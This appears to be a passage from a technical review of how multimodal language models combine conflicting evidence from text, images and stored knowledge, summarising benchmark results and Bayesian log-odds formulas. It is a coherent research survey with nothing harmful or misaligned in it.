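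Llama-4 Maverick, by contrast, was most accurate with both inputs on all three tasks, and its error was lower than the reference's. This is possible because the reference is only the best weighted average, and a model can combine inputs in more flexible ways. Ma and colleagues found that a random forest, a statistical method that can fit many irregular patterns, predicted Llama's combined answers better than any weighted average did. Because the method is so flexible, this result only modestly supports their explanation.

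BayesBench's consistency score instead measures how a model's reliance on earlier values changes when its inputs change. People who are unsure of what they see tend to shift their estimates towards values they have seen before. Ma and colleagues estimated how much weight each model gave to such a prior, then made five changes that should increase it: two kinds of blur, a longer history of earlier trials, and two additions to the system prompt. A model gets one point if the weight stays the same or rises and loses one if it falls. It gets zero if it all but ignores the current stimulus. The maximum across three tasks is 15.

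GPT-5 Mini has the best consistency score of the nine models even though it combines text and images poorly. Its published task scores add up to 11.9, compared with 10.9 for Llama-4 Maverick. One reason is that the score counts only the direction of each change, so a model whose weights never changed would get a perfect score. The blur tests also use the image alone, so they show whether a model relies more on earlier values when the image is blurred, not whether it relies more on the text. A separate analysis of the line-ratio task tests this more directly, and in it many of the models gave a blurred image less weight relative to the text.

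### Varying the quality of both inputs

BayesBench blurred only the images. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) also varied the precision of the text, in a September experiment with six open models. The image showed a red marker on a ruled line from 0 to 1, at six levels of blur and noise. A sentence gave the marker's position at six levels of precision, either exactly or as a range such as "between 0.4 and 0.6". Xie and Alanwar measured each model's errors with each input alone, then made the two inputs disagree by 0.05 or 0.10 and estimated how far the answers moved with the image.

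All six models gave the image more weight in the conditions where the rule requires it, but they adjusted too little. In the table, a slope of 1 means the model's weight on the image changes as much as the ideal weight does, and a slope of 0 means it doesn't change at all.

| Model | Slope if the text's errors follow a bell curve | Slope if every value in the stated range is equally likely |
|---|---|---|
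| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Idefics3-8B | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 0.23 | 0.11 |

The two columns differ because the ideal depends on how the sentence is read. Taken literally, "between 0.4 and 0.6" rules out 0.7, but if the range is read as a bell curve, 0.7 is only less likely. The literal reading is better, and by that standard no model reached the ideal. The models' average weight on the image ranged from 0.01 to 0.49, while the ideal values ranged from 0.15 to 0.54.

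The models often did not combine the inputs at all. Between 39% and 78% of the individual answers were exactly the midpoint of the range in the sentence. As Xie and Alanwar point out, an average weight of 0.3 on the image often means that a model copied the text on most trials and read the image on the rest. In that case, reliability affects how often the model switches source, which is a cruder process than the one Alais and Burr found in people.

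The models didn't always favour the text. When the image was clear and the sentence gave the exact position, Qwen3-VL-32B put 0.70 of the weight on the image, although a careful reader would have used the sentence. The behaviour also didn't depend on an instruction to combine the sources. When Xie and Alanwar removed that instruction for five of the models, the slopes stayed between 0.21 and 0.71.

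In a related experiment, Xie and Alanwar tested stored knowledge against the image. They recoloured objects in photographs, making bananas purple, for example, and asked for the colour of "the banana" or of "the object". Models were less likely to report the colour shown when the question named the banana. In five of the six models, the drop in that colour's probability, relative to asking about "the object", grew from 6–12% to 10–36% as Xie and Alanwar drained colour from the photograph. Stored knowledge therefore counted for more as the visual evidence got weaker, which the rule would predict.

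### What training teaches a model to ignore

An input can be perfectly reliable and still have little influence if the model never needed it in training. Xie and Alanwar tested this with OpenVLA-OFT, a model that controls a simulated robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. In one set of tasks, the same scene allowed ten different goals, so only the instruction identified the right one. When the researchers replaced the instruction with one for another goal, the robot carried out the new instruction 97% of the time. In another set, the arrangement of objects had always revealed the task during training, and the robot followed the new instruction at most 1% of the time, although it was just as clear.

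A second robot model, π~0.5~, followed the swapped instruction 28% of the time in those scenes, so the neglect depends partly on how a model is trained. Xie and Alanwar also tried to cause it deliberately by training OpenVLA-OFT with a coloured square in every camera image that identified the task. The robot still followed conflicting instructions 92% of the time, compared with 93% for a version trained without the square, so redundancy in training doesn't by itself make a model drop an input. They attribute this to the model having already learned to get the information from the instruction, which made learning the square unnecessary.

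### Confidence and the balance point

Most conflict tests have no numerical error to measure. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Modalities Conflict*, used the model's confidence instead. They measured the entropy of its answer with each input alone. Entropy is close to zero when nearly all the probability is on one word, and it rises as the probability spreads over several. For each conflict, they then calculated

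$$\text{relative uncertainty} = \frac{2\,(H_{\text{text}} - H_{\text{image}})}{H_{\text{text}} + H_{\text{image}}}$$

where *H* is the entropy with that input alone. Negative values mean the model is more confident with the text. If the entropies are 0.2 for the text and 0.6 for the image, the relative uncertainty is −1.

Each item paired a picture of coloured shapes with a text that contradicted it. The researchers made the pictures harder by shrinking or partly covering the target shape, and the texts harder by making them indirect. For example, an easy text says that the square is blue, and a harder one says that it has the same colour as a morpho butterfly's wings. All six models, from the LLaVA and Qwen families, became steadily less likely to follow the text as its uncertainty rose relative to the picture's.

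The point where the curve crosses 50% varied between models. This is the model's balance point, the relative uncertainty at which it follows text and image equally often. A model with a balance point of −1 would be evenly split in the example above, even though its entropy was three times as high with the image as with the text, so it favours images. The Qwen models had negative balance points, while those of the LLaVA models were close to zero or positive.

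Balance points can show which model prefers images more when the rate of following the image is misleading. Qwen2-VL followed the image more often than Qwen2.5-VL, but it was also better at interpreting these particular pictures, so the image was the easier input in more of the conflicts. Qwen2.5-VL had the more negative balance point and kept following the image even when the text was considerably easier.

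The measure depends only on the ratio of the two entropies, so 0.01 against 0.03 gives the same −1 as 0.5 against 1.5, even though in the first case the model is almost certain with either input. *When Modalities Conflict* reports that the balance points moved closer to zero for items with high total entropy. Entropy also measures the model's confidence, which can be high even when the model is wrong, whereas Ernst and Banks measured reliability by how much people's judgements varied. A model that follows whichever input makes it more confident will choose well only if its confidence is well founded.

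### When one source becomes hard to read

Ghosh and colleagues tested the effect of legibility by pairing an image with a conflicting text and damaging one of the two at a time. Their arithmetic items paired a picture of one typed problem with the text of another. Their chart items, like the sales example, paired a chart with a written report on the same question. They damaged images with blur, noise and lower contrast, and damaged text by deleting or replacing up to 35% of the characters.

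They measured the preference with a margin based on log-probabilities:

$$m = \frac{\ln P(\text{text's answer})}{\text{tokens in that answer}} - \frac{\ln P(\text{image's answer})}{\text{tokens in that answer}}$$

A positive margin means the model favours the text. Dividing by the number of tokens reduces the disadvantage of longer answers, whose probabilities are products of more terms. When each answer is a single token, the margin is the log-odds. The 75.4% agreement with written answers on arithmetic is an average across models, and agreement was as low as 58.6% for Qwen2-VL-2B when the text was damaged.

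The table shows how far the median margin moved towards the intact source under the heaviest damage. The arithmetic figures are for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Model | Arithmetic, image damaged | Arithmetic, text damaged | Charts, chart damaged | Charts, report damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 0.06 | 1.19 | 2.96 | 1.69 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.86 | 1.01 | 3.24 | 1.78 |
| Idefics3-8B | 0.75 | 4.84 | 7.38 | 4.48 |
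| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.02 | 1.98 | 2.75 | 1.51 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.01 | 0.65 | 1.98 | 1.59 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 0.06 | 1.40 | 3.45 | 2.56 |

On arithmetic, five of the six models moved clearly more when the text was damaged than when the image was. The sixth, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, showed almost no difference on these problems, and on a second set it moved more when the image was damaged. On charts, all six moved more when the chart was damaged.

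Blur may destroy more information than missing letters do. To correct for this, Ghosh and colleagues measured how much accuracy each model lost when it had only the damaged source, then divided the shift in margin by that loss. For Idefics3 on charts, this ratio was 7.2 for the chart and 4.9 for the report. The pattern held in all six models on charts and in the same five on arithmetic. Each estimate uses only three levels of damage, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

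The reversal also appeared when a picture of a plain table replaced the chart, so bars and axes aren't the cause. Two newer models, GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash, showed the same pattern on charts, but InternVL2-8B didn't. All three were tested only on their written answers. On arithmetic, GPT-5.6-Luna's answers shifted more in response to text.

### What the reversal measures

Models could respond strongly to bad text in one setting and to bad images in the other without adjusting how they weigh either source, and this is the simpler explanation. Suppose, as in the log-odds model of conflicts, that each source adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. If the chart adds 3 towards its answer and the report adds 2 towards the other, making the chart unreadable shifts the preference by 3, and making the report unreadable shifts it by 2. The larger shift comes from degrading whichever source had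 more influence when both were clear.

The written answers fit this explanation. When the chart was damaged, Qwen2-VL-2B's rate of following the report rose by 93 percentage points, which is possible only if it had followed the chart on at least 93% of those items beforehand. When the report was damaged, the rate of following the chart rose by only 5 points because it was already near its maximum. Correcting for lost accuracy doesn't remove this effect, because two sources that lose the same share of their accuracy may have started with very different influence on the answer.

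On this reading, the reversal is weaker evidence about how models respond to damage, but it is still strong evidence against a fixed preference for one modality. The same models relied mainly on typed text in one task and mainly on the image in the other. Explicitness can't explain the preference for charts, because the report stated its figure in words. But the chart and the report answer the same question, whereas the arithmetic sources contain unrelated problems, so in the arithmetic task the model is also choosing which problem to solve.

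Models could still have a weaker fixed preference, a constant lean towards one input that adds to the strength of the evidence. Some results hint at this. Qwen2.5-VL leaned strongly towards images in *When Modalities Conflict*, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B was the only model that didn't favour text on arithmetic. LLaVA-1.6, from a family with neutral or text-leaning balance points, showed the smallest difference between chart and report. Measuring each model's balance point separately on arithmetic and on charts would show whether the lean stays constant across tasks.

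## Can the outcome of a conflict be predicted from its parts?

A model may follow the text because the text is stronger evidence, or because the model is biased towards text. If researchers can measure the strength of the evidence and the bias separately, they should be able to predict how the model will answer when two inputs disagree. Barua and colleagues tested a formula for this in October 2026, and it works well for conflicts between a text and an image. Conflicts between an image and stored knowledge are much harder to predict, partly because nobody can remove a model's knowledge to see how it would answer from the image alone.

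### From Bayes' rule to a formula

Suppose again that the note supports 60 and the chart supports 40. This time we take the log-odds of 60 over 40, so positive values favour the text's answer and negative values favour the image's.

According to Bayes' rule, the probability of an answer after seeing some evidence is proportional to its probability beforehand, multiplied by the probability of that evidence if the answer is true. Writing this out for 60 and for 40, dividing one by the other and taking logarithms gives

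$$\ln\frac{P(60 \mid T, V)}{P(40 \mid T, V)} = \ln\frac{P(T, V \mid 60)}{P(T, V \mid 40)} + \ln\frac{P(60)}{P(40)}$$

where *T* is the text and *V* the image. The last term is the prior. The term before it compares how likely this note and this chart would be if the true figure were 60 with how likely they would be if it were 40.

Barua and colleagues then assume that the text and the image are independent once the answer is fixed. If the true figure is 60, for instance, the wording of the note gives no further hint about what the chart shows. This would be false if someone had copied both from the same faulty spreadsheet. Under the assumption, the probability of the pair is a product, and the logarithm of a product is a sum:

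$$\text{joint log-odds} = \underbrace{\ln\frac{P(T \mid 60)}{P(T \mid 40)}}_{e_T} + \underbrace{\ln\frac{P(V \mid 60)}{P(V \mid 40)}}_{e_V} + \text{prior}$$

The terms *e~T~* and *e~V~* are the evidence from the text and from the image. Researchers can't measure them directly, because the measurements give the probability of an answer given a note, not of a note given an answer. But by Bayes' rule, when the model has only the note, its log-odds equal *e~T~* plus the prior. Subtracting the prior gives *e~T~*, and the same subtraction with only the image gives *e~V~*.

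So far the formula has nothing to fit. Three measurements (question only, question with text, question with image) predict the fourth. But a model may count one kind of evidence for less when it has both inputs than when it has one, so Barua and colleagues add a weight for each modality:

$$\text{joint log-odds} = w_T\, e_T + w_V\, e_V + \text{prior}$$

These weights differ from the ones in the rule for combining the senses, where a source's weight falls as it becomes less reliable. Here, blurring the chart reduces its evidence, *e~V~*, but not its weight, which is the same for every item in a dataset. The ratio of the two weights is the model's lean.

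### A worked example

Suppose the model gives these answers about the company's sales:

| What the model receives | Probability of 60 | Log-odds | Evidence after subtracting the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 45% | −0.2 | (this is the prior) |
| Question and note | 98.7% | +4.3 | +4.5 |
| Question and chart | 10% | −2.2 | −2.0 |

If the weights are 0.6 for text and 1 for images, the joint log-odds are 0.6 × 4.5 + 1 × (−2) − 0.2 = 0.5, which gives a 62% chance of answering 60. The model weights the image more heavily but still tends to follow the text, because the note is much stronger evidence. With both weights at 1, the log-odds would be 2.3 and the chance 91%.

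A vaguer note could reverse the result even if the lean stayed the same. If the note's evidence fell from 4.5 to 3, the log-odds would be −0.4, and the chance of answering 60 would fall to 40%. A test that records only the answers would count the original case as a preference for text and the case with the vaguer note as a preference for images.

### Fitting on the edges, testing in the middle

Barua and colleagues used 2,765 conflicts about scanned documents, everyday photographs and street scenes. They blurred the images at six levels, including no blur, and replaced words in the texts with random ones at six levels, from none of the words to all of them. Combining every blur level with every replacement level gives 36 conditions.

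They fitted the weights only on the 11 conditions along two edges of the grid, where at most one input was damaged. They then predicted the log-odds for new items in the other 25 conditions, where both inputs were damaged. This tests whether the evidence adds as the formula requires.

The formula explained 80–86% of the variation in the log-odds for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash, and 69% for Gemma 3 4B. For larger versions of three of these models, it explained 76–87%. The wide range of conditions probably raises these percentages, because some of the variation comes from the difference between a readable text and a string of random words, which is easier to predict than the difference between two readable texts.

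### Would a simpler rule do as well?

A good fit doesn't show that the models add evidence, since another rule might fit equally well. The table gives the share of variation that five rules explained on the same test:

| Rule | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen3.5-4B | Gemma 3 4B | GLM-4.6V-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow whichever input gives more extreme log-odds | 61% | 45% | 47% | 59% |
| Add the evidence, both weights fixed at 1 | 72% | 48% | 50% | 63% |
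| Add the evidence with fitted weights | 85% | 80% | 69% | 86% |
| The same, plus a term for text and image interacting | 85% | 80% | 69% | 86% |
| The same, with a fitted weight for the prior and a constant | 85% | 82% | 69% | 87% |

A researcher who has only the three separate measurements, and no conflicts to fit the weights on, can explain roughly half to three-quarters of the variation. Explaining more requires first observing how the model handles some real conflicts and fitting the weights to them.

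Barua and colleagues take the top rule's poor performance as evidence that models blend their inputs instead of switching to the more confident one. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the top rule has no fitted weights. It loses to the other rule without fitted weights by only about three percentage points on three of the models, and by 11 on Qwen2.5-VL-3B. A switching rule with a fitted bias toward one input might have done better.

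A random forest provides better evidence, because it could have learned a switching rule from the same three measurements. Fitted on all 36 conditions, it beat the weighted sum by at most 1.5 points. Few rules based on these measurements could therefore do much better than adding. The forest did no better on Gemma 3, which suggests that the wrong rule isn't the main reason for that model's weaker fit. The measurements may be the problem. Gemma's probabilities depended so much on details such as capital letters that Barua and colleagues had to supply the opening words of its replies, using one phrase for the prior and a different one for the other conditions.

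Blending log-odds doesn't produce compromise answers. A model with log-odds of 0.5 still outputs either 60 or 40, and a slightly clearer chart can change which one. This is compatible with the midpoint copying that Xie and Alanwar found. In 39% of their conflicts, the marker in the image lay outside the range stated in the text, so no answer could fully agree with both.

### Do the weights carry over?

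If the weights describe the model rather than one kind of damage, they should still work when the damage changes. Barua and colleagues tested this by blacking out pixels instead of blurring them, and by rewriting the texts so that they stayed fluent but supported the answer less and less. The first version of one text stated that the brand name "Rossignol" was clearly visible on a pair of skis. Later versions mentioned partial lettering, then a well-known French brand, and finally no brand at all.

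They measured the evidence again under the new damage but kept the old weights. The resulting predictions explained at most 2.1 percentage points less of the variation than predictions with newly fitted weights. Refitting changed the ratio between the weights by less than 10% in every case. This is the best support for treating evidence and weight as separate, because the evidence changed a lot between the two experiments while the ratio between the weights hardly changed.

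The weights don't necessarily carry over to a different kind of question, so a single ratio for a model can hide differences. Qwen2.5-VL-3B weighted text and images almost equally on documents, with a ratio of 1.06, but favoured text on everyday photographs, where the ratio was 1.45.

### Why the text so often wins

With undamaged inputs, the text was stronger evidence than the image for every model on every dataset. The ranges below cover the three datasets:

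| Model | Strength of text evidence relative to image evidence | Weight on text relative to weight on images |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 1.4–2.7 | 1.06–1.45 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.4–2.9 | 0.56–0.68 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.4–3.8 | 0.96–1.27 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 1.9–3.1 | 0.56–0.65 |

Qwen3.5 and GLM weighted images more heavily on all three datasets, whereas Gemma 3 was close to neutral. The texts state the answer outright, so even a model with no lean would usually follow them. Gemma 3 followed the text more often than the other two, but mostly because its lean did less to offset this advantage. "Blind faith in text" is therefore a poor description of these models.

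Qwen3.5 appeared to change its preference between tasks, although the ratio of its text weight to its image weight was almost the same on documents (0.66) and street scenes (0.68). On documents, the text evidence was 1.44 times as strong as the image evidence, so the two nearly cancelled out after weighting, and the model leaned towards the image's answer. On street scenes, the text evidence was 2.88 times as strong, so it still contributed almost twice as much as the image after weighting, and the model leaned towards the text's answer.

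The text is "stronger evidence" partly because the models misread some of the images. They favoured the intended answer on 92–96% of items when given only the text, but on 69–91% when given only the image, with the lowest rates on street scenes. Each misreading lowers the average evidence from the images, so a low average can mean either that the images are weak evidence throughout or that the models read some clearly and misread others. The formula does not distinguish these cases, but a better image encoder might fix only the misreadings.

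The same measurements could answer questions that earlier conflict tests left open. In Billa's speech test, measuring the log-odds with the question alone, the recording alone, the transcript alone, and the recording and transcript together would show whether speech is weaker evidence than writing or gets less weight. Similar measurements would show whether models rely more on images for harder problems because the text becomes weaker evidence or because the weight given to each input changes.

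### What the weights may include

All the prompts put the image first, then the text, then the question. Li and colleagues found that models follow an attachment more when it comes after the conflicting description, so the fitted weights probably include an effect of position. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's lean towards text, for example, might shrink or disappear if the image came last. Refitting the weights with the order reversed would show how much of the lean comes from modality rather than position.

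The formula also predicts log-odds scores, not written answers. To compare the two, Barua and colleagues had the models reason and then choose between the answers, with the options in both orders. They dropped the 20–25% of cases in which the choice changed with the order. In the rest, the choice matched the sign of the log-odds 75–82% of the time. Agreement rose to 82–94% for the third of cases with the most extreme log-odds, so the formula is less useful for close conflicts, where a prediction would be most valuable.

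The scores are not exact log-odds either, because Barua and colleagues, like Ghosh and colleagues, averaged the log-probability over the tokens of each answer, whereas Bayes' rule uses the total. The formula comes from Bayes' rule, but its weights are fitted to the data. An ideal reasoner with independent evidence would give both inputs a weight of 1. In a fit to averages across items, Qwen3.5 and GLM gave images a weight close to 1, but text only 0.55–0.74. They thus favoured images mostly because they underweighted text. That could be sensible for a model trained on many unreliable captions, but the experiment doesn't test the cause.

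### When the image contradicts stored knowledge

Some conflicts are between an image and what the model already expects, with no text evidence. Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *Pixels Versus Priors*, built Visual CounterFact, a dataset of these conflicts. They took objects with a typical colour, such as strawberries, and changed the hue within the object's outline to one that a model had rated unlikely. They also took pairs of objects that differ at least tenfold in real size and resized them so that, for example, a fly appears bigger than a strawberry. The dataset has 575 colour conflicts and 877 size conflicts, each with an unaltered counterpart.

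The researchers asked two kinds of question about each picture. "What color is this strawberry?" should be answered from the image, and "What color are most strawberries?" from stored knowledge. These are the accuracies on colour:

| Model | "This", altered image | "Most", ordinary image | "Most", altered image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 81.7% | 84.2% | 37.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 83.7% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
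| Janus-Pro-7B | 82.6% | 84.5% | 43.3% |

The models had little trouble reporting that a pictured strawberry was blue. They did worse when asked about strawberries in general, where the picture should have made almost no difference. The effect was larger for size, with Qwen2-VL falling from 96.6% to 23.2%. In the formula, one odd strawberry is very weak evidence about most strawberries, but the models responded as though it were strong evidence.

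*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) reports the same failure in five models. They scored 86–96% when nothing conflicted, but 17.7–55.7% when the question asked for stored knowledge and the image contradicted it. Accuracy on these conflicts was higher in larger models, rising from 17.7% to 55.7% between the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen-VL, and from 32.4% to 44.6% between the 3-billion- and 10-billion-parameter versions of PaliGemma.

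These results are compatible with the example of the pirate whose eagle becomes a parrot, where knowledge overrides the image, because the same model can make both errors and each kind of question can reveal only one. A model errs by following the image when the question is about most strawberries, and by following its expectations when the question is about the bird in the pirate picture.

### Each model has its own prior

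Most tests of this kind assume that all models have the same priors. *Seeing is Believing* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) checked this assumption and found that agreement between models' priors was below 80%. For example, one small model's prior was that dolphins are pink, so a picture of a pink dolphin doesn't contradict it. The paper also found that models could answer more than 15% of the items in existing tests without the image. Some of these answers were lucky guesses, and others came from questions that hinted at the answer, such as one asking what is "unusual" about a rose's colour.

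Their benchmark, ViSiP-Bench, therefore finds each model's prior before testing it. It contains 4,500 pictures of rare but possible things, such as a square watermelon, each with a four-option question. The model answers first without the image and then with it. Each model is scored only on the items it got wrong without the image. The prior adherence rate is the share of these items on which the model gives the same answer with the image.

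| Model | Repeats its original answer | Gives the image's answer | Share of errors that repeat the original answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 63.2% | 28.8% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37.0% | 54.9% | 82% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 51.5% | 42.9% | 90% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 30.0% | 63.0% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | 26.0% | 69.9% | 87% |

The last column follows from the other two. More than 80% of the models' errors match the original answer. Each question has three wrong options, so only a third would match if the errors were random. Measuring the prior therefore lets a researcher predict fairly reliably what a model will say if it misreports an unusual picture, but not when it will misreport one.

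In Ma and colleagues' overall figures, the rate of failure to follow the prior fell with model size in all six open model families, apart from a negligible rise from 36.8% to 37.0% between the two largest InternVL3 models. These figures don't support their conclusion that adherence to the prior doesn't improve with scale, though it may hold for some of the six categories of question. Together with the results from *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, the overall trend suggests that larger models are better at using whichever source the question calls for.

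ViSiP-Bench also measures the visual information gain, which is how strongly the image favors the correct answer over all the others. If the image raises the correct answer's probability from 10% to 70%, the gain is 3.0. A large gain doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because the outcome also depends on the prior, the probability the model gave that answer without the image. If the prior is close to zero, the gain can exceed 15 and still leave the correct answer below 50%. This may be why InternVL3-78B had a higher average gain than InternVL3.5-38B (12.8 against 10.1) but slightly lower accuracy (61.3% against 63.0%).

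### Clarity and the strength of the prior

In November 2026, Vankadaru and DuTell published a formula for these conflicts. They mainly used WHOOPS, a set of pictures that defy common sense, and had each model complete a statement about the picture. A conflict counted for a model only if the model gave the expected answer when it had no image, which left about 400 per model. They then blurred the images or added noise, and fitted

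$$\ln\frac{P(\text{image wins})}{P(\text{prior wins})} = a \ln\frac{1}{1+\sigma^2} - b\,\pi + c$$

where *σ* is the radius of the blur in pixels and *π* is how strongly the model favoured the expected answer without the image, compared with the median item. The noise versions use a similar measure of clarity. For a clean image, the first term is zero.

For LLaVA-1.5-7B, *a* was 0.31 and *b* was 0.22. The strongest blur, with a radius of 8 pixels, lowers the log-odds that the image wins by 1.3, enough to reduce a 77% chance to 48%. One extra unit of prior log-odds would reduce the same 77% to 73%.

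Blur and the prior both had effects in the expected direction on all eleven open models. Both effects were statistically clear on every model except Gemma 3 12B, where the effect of the prior was not. Blur had about the same effect whether the prior was weak or strong, so the two effects add, as the evidence and the prior do in Barua and colleagues' formula.

A study that blurs its images before the model resizes them could wrongly conclude that image quality doesn't affect the model's answers. LLaVA-1.5 shrinks every picture to 336 by 336 pixels, which removes most of a blur applied to the full-size original. Blurring before shrinking gave an *a* of only 0.06.

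Three newer commercial models showed a similar pattern but followed their priors less often. GPT-6.1 Sol gave the image's answer in 90% of conflicts when the image was clean and 76% when it was most blurred. Claude Sonnet 5.5 went from 92% to 84%, and Gemini 4 Argon from 95% to 91%. The effect of the prior was statistically clear only for GPT-6.1 Sol. Vankadaru and DuTell had to estimate the commercial models' priors from the average of the open models, a weak substitute because priors differ so much between models.

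To investigate where the priors come from, they also counted phrases in a 2.6-trillion-token collection of web text. The prior tended to be stronger the more often the expected answer followed the statement's wording in that text, relative to the image's answer, with a rank correlation of 0.50–0.54 on five models. The correlation was much weaker for the colours in Visual CounterFact, at 0.12–0.17 after allowing for how common each word is, so word counts can't replace querying the model.

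### Why the two formulas fit so differently

For all its consistency, the clarity and prior formula explains only 3–10% of the deviance on new items. Deviance measures how far the predicted probabilities are from what happened, and 0% is what one would get by predicting the overall average every time. If one picks an image that won and one that lost, the formula ranks them correctly 60–71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Barua and colleagues' formula explained 69–86%, but the two figures measure different things:

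| | Text against image | Image against stored knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| What the formula predicts | The log-odds on each item | Which answer wins |
| Measure of the image's evidence | The model's log-odds with that image alone | The amount of blur or noise |
| What the researchers varied | Both inputs, from clean to unreadable | The image only |
| Share explained on new items | 69–86% of the variation | 3–10% of the deviance |

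Part of the gap comes from predicting a winner instead of a score. Suppose a formula correctly splits the conflicts into two halves, and the image wins 60% of the time in one and 90% in the other. The formula would be useful, but it would explain only 11% of the deviance.

This can't account for the whole gap, because the gap is still large on a similar scale. Vankadaru and DuTell also tried to predict the score itself, and the model's log-odds without the image explained 9–29% of the variation in its log-odds with the image. Including the amount of blur or noise raised this by at most five percentage points.

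The measure of the image's evidence probably matters most. Most of the relevant evidence is in one object, so pictures of a large eagle and a tiny one can offer very different evidence at the same level of blur. The formula measures evidence only by blur, so it treats all clean images as equally convincing. Vankadaru and DuTell restored only the surprising object in heavily blurred pictures, about a tenth of the pixels. This raised the image's win rate by 10–35 percentage points on nine models, while restoring an equal area elsewhere changed it by between −2 and +6 points.

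Barua and colleagues avoided the problem by giving the model each image without the text. That isn't possible when the image conflicts with the model's stored knowledge, because the condition with only the image and the question already contains the conflict. Subtracting the prior from the log-odds in that condition would give an estimate of the image's evidence, but adding the prior back would then reproduce the result by definition, so it would not be a real prediction.

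Vankadaru and DuTell therefore needed an outside measure of what each image shows. They tried CLIP, the image encoder used in the LLaVA models, which can score how well an image matches a phrase. It scored the image's answer higher on 81% of the clean images, but using its scores instead of the blur level worsened predictions on new items. CLIP's scores may differ too much from what the language model gets from the same image.

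A neutral question might work better, such as the one Xie and Alanwar asked about "the object" in their photographs of recoloured bananas. The log-odds from such a question could serve as the image-only measurement, and asking about the banana with no image would give the prior. If the two added up to the log-odds when the model is asked about the banana in the picture, the formula for text against images would also cover images against stored knowledge.

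## Do background instructions work as background beliefs do?

A model's expectation can come from its training, as when an image contradicts stored knowledge, or from the prompt. If the user adds "Companies of this size usually sell about 60", the sentence doesn't report this company's sales, but it may still shift the answer from 40 towards 60. Background beliefs affect people similarly, and we can use the comparison to predict how large the shift should be and when it should disappear.

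### What background beliefs do in people

A doctor who knows that a patient has a fever and a cough will more readily see pneumonia in a faint shadow on an X-ray, because the history leads the doctor to expect it. Background knowledge can also change how far the doctor trusts the picture, for instance if the patient moved during the scan. It can also affect what counts as evidence. If a patient fell last night, a line across a rib is little evidence of a new fracture if the doctor knows that the same rib broke ten years ago.

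Expectations matter most when a picture allows more than one reading. The best-known example is the duck-rabbit, a drawing in which the same shape can be a beak or a pair of ears. *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?* (Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which language, expectation and accompanying sounds changed which reading people reported. Changes to the picture itself, such as rotating it, also had an effect. The two kinds of influence were partly independent and roughly additive.

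Beliefs can also affect judgments that should not depend on them. For example, someone might argue that all flowers need water and roses need water, so roses are flowers. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises, just as mice aren't insects because all insects need oxygen and mice need oxygen. Even when asked to judge only the logic, people accept an invalid argument more often if they already believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. A model that responds to background as people do may therefore be responding badly.

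### Four tests

In the formula for conflicts between text and images, an expectation belongs in the prior, whereas a belief about a source changes how much that source's evidence counts. The two leave different traces. Suppose that the sentence about companies of this size adds 1.5 to the log-odds of 60 over 40, and that a different sentence, "The chart may be out of date", halves the chart's evidence. The table gives the probability of answering 60, with the log-odds in brackets:

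| What the model receives | No background | "Usually about 60" | "Chart may be out of date" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 45% (−0.2) | 79% (+1.3) | 45% (−0.2) |
| Blurred chart showing 40 | 27% (−1.0) | 62% (+0.5) | 35% (−0.6) |
| Clear chart showing 40 | 10% (−2.2) | 33% (−0.7) | 23% (−1.2) |
| Very clear chart showing 40 | 0.2% (−6.0) | 1.1% (−4.5) | 4.3% (−3.1) |

If an instruction works as an expectation does, it should pass four tests:

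- It changes the answer when there is no evidence, as in the top row.
- It moves the log-odds by the same amount whether the evidence is clear or unclear, even though the change in percentage points varies a lot.
- It counts as much as an equally strong expectation from training. If the model already leaned 79% towards 60 for some famous company, the same chart should have the same effect on it there.
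- Strong enough evidence overcomes it.

A model that treated the sentence as an order to answer "60" would fail the second and last tests, because it would give that answer whatever the chart showed. The warning about the chart fails the first two tests, but it works as a belief about a source should. Failing these tests is therefore a problem only for instructions meant to set an expectation.

The tests also can't always distinguish a prior from independent evidence, because Bayes' rule adds both to the log-odds in the same way. "A colleague thinks it was 60" could therefore produce the same figures as "Usually about 60". To tell them apart, a researcher could ask about a second company of the same size, where a general expectation should still apply but the colleague's remark should not.

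### Stated expectations and learned ones

Vankadaru and DuTell compared stated and learned expectations in three LLaVA-family models, using their pictures that defy common sense. To strengthen or weaken the expected answer, they added words before the statement the model had to complete. The results moved in the predicted direction, and the formula fitted to the original items also predicted the results for the modified ones.

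However, a given change in the prior had a larger effect when it came from the added words than when it came from differences between items. Taken at face value, this result means the models fail the third test by giving a stated expectation too much influence.

Part of the gap may be statistical, because the weight on learned expectations (0.15 to 0.22 in these three models) comes from comparing different pictures. Pictures with strong priors may also differ in other ways, such as the size of the surprising object, and random error in the measured priors tends to make the fitted weight too small. Adding words to one item avoids much of this because the picture stays the same.

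The other possibility is that the added words do more than set an expectation. In a separate experiment, Vankadaru and DuTell removed the picture and put a single sentence in its place, which asserted what the picture had shown. For the picture of the pirate, that would mean stating that the bird is an eagle. The table shows how often the surprising answer won:

| Model | Neither picture nor sentence | Picture | Sentence |
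|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 7% | 74% | 95% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6% | 74% | 98% |
| BakLLaVA-7B | 13% | 76% | 96% |

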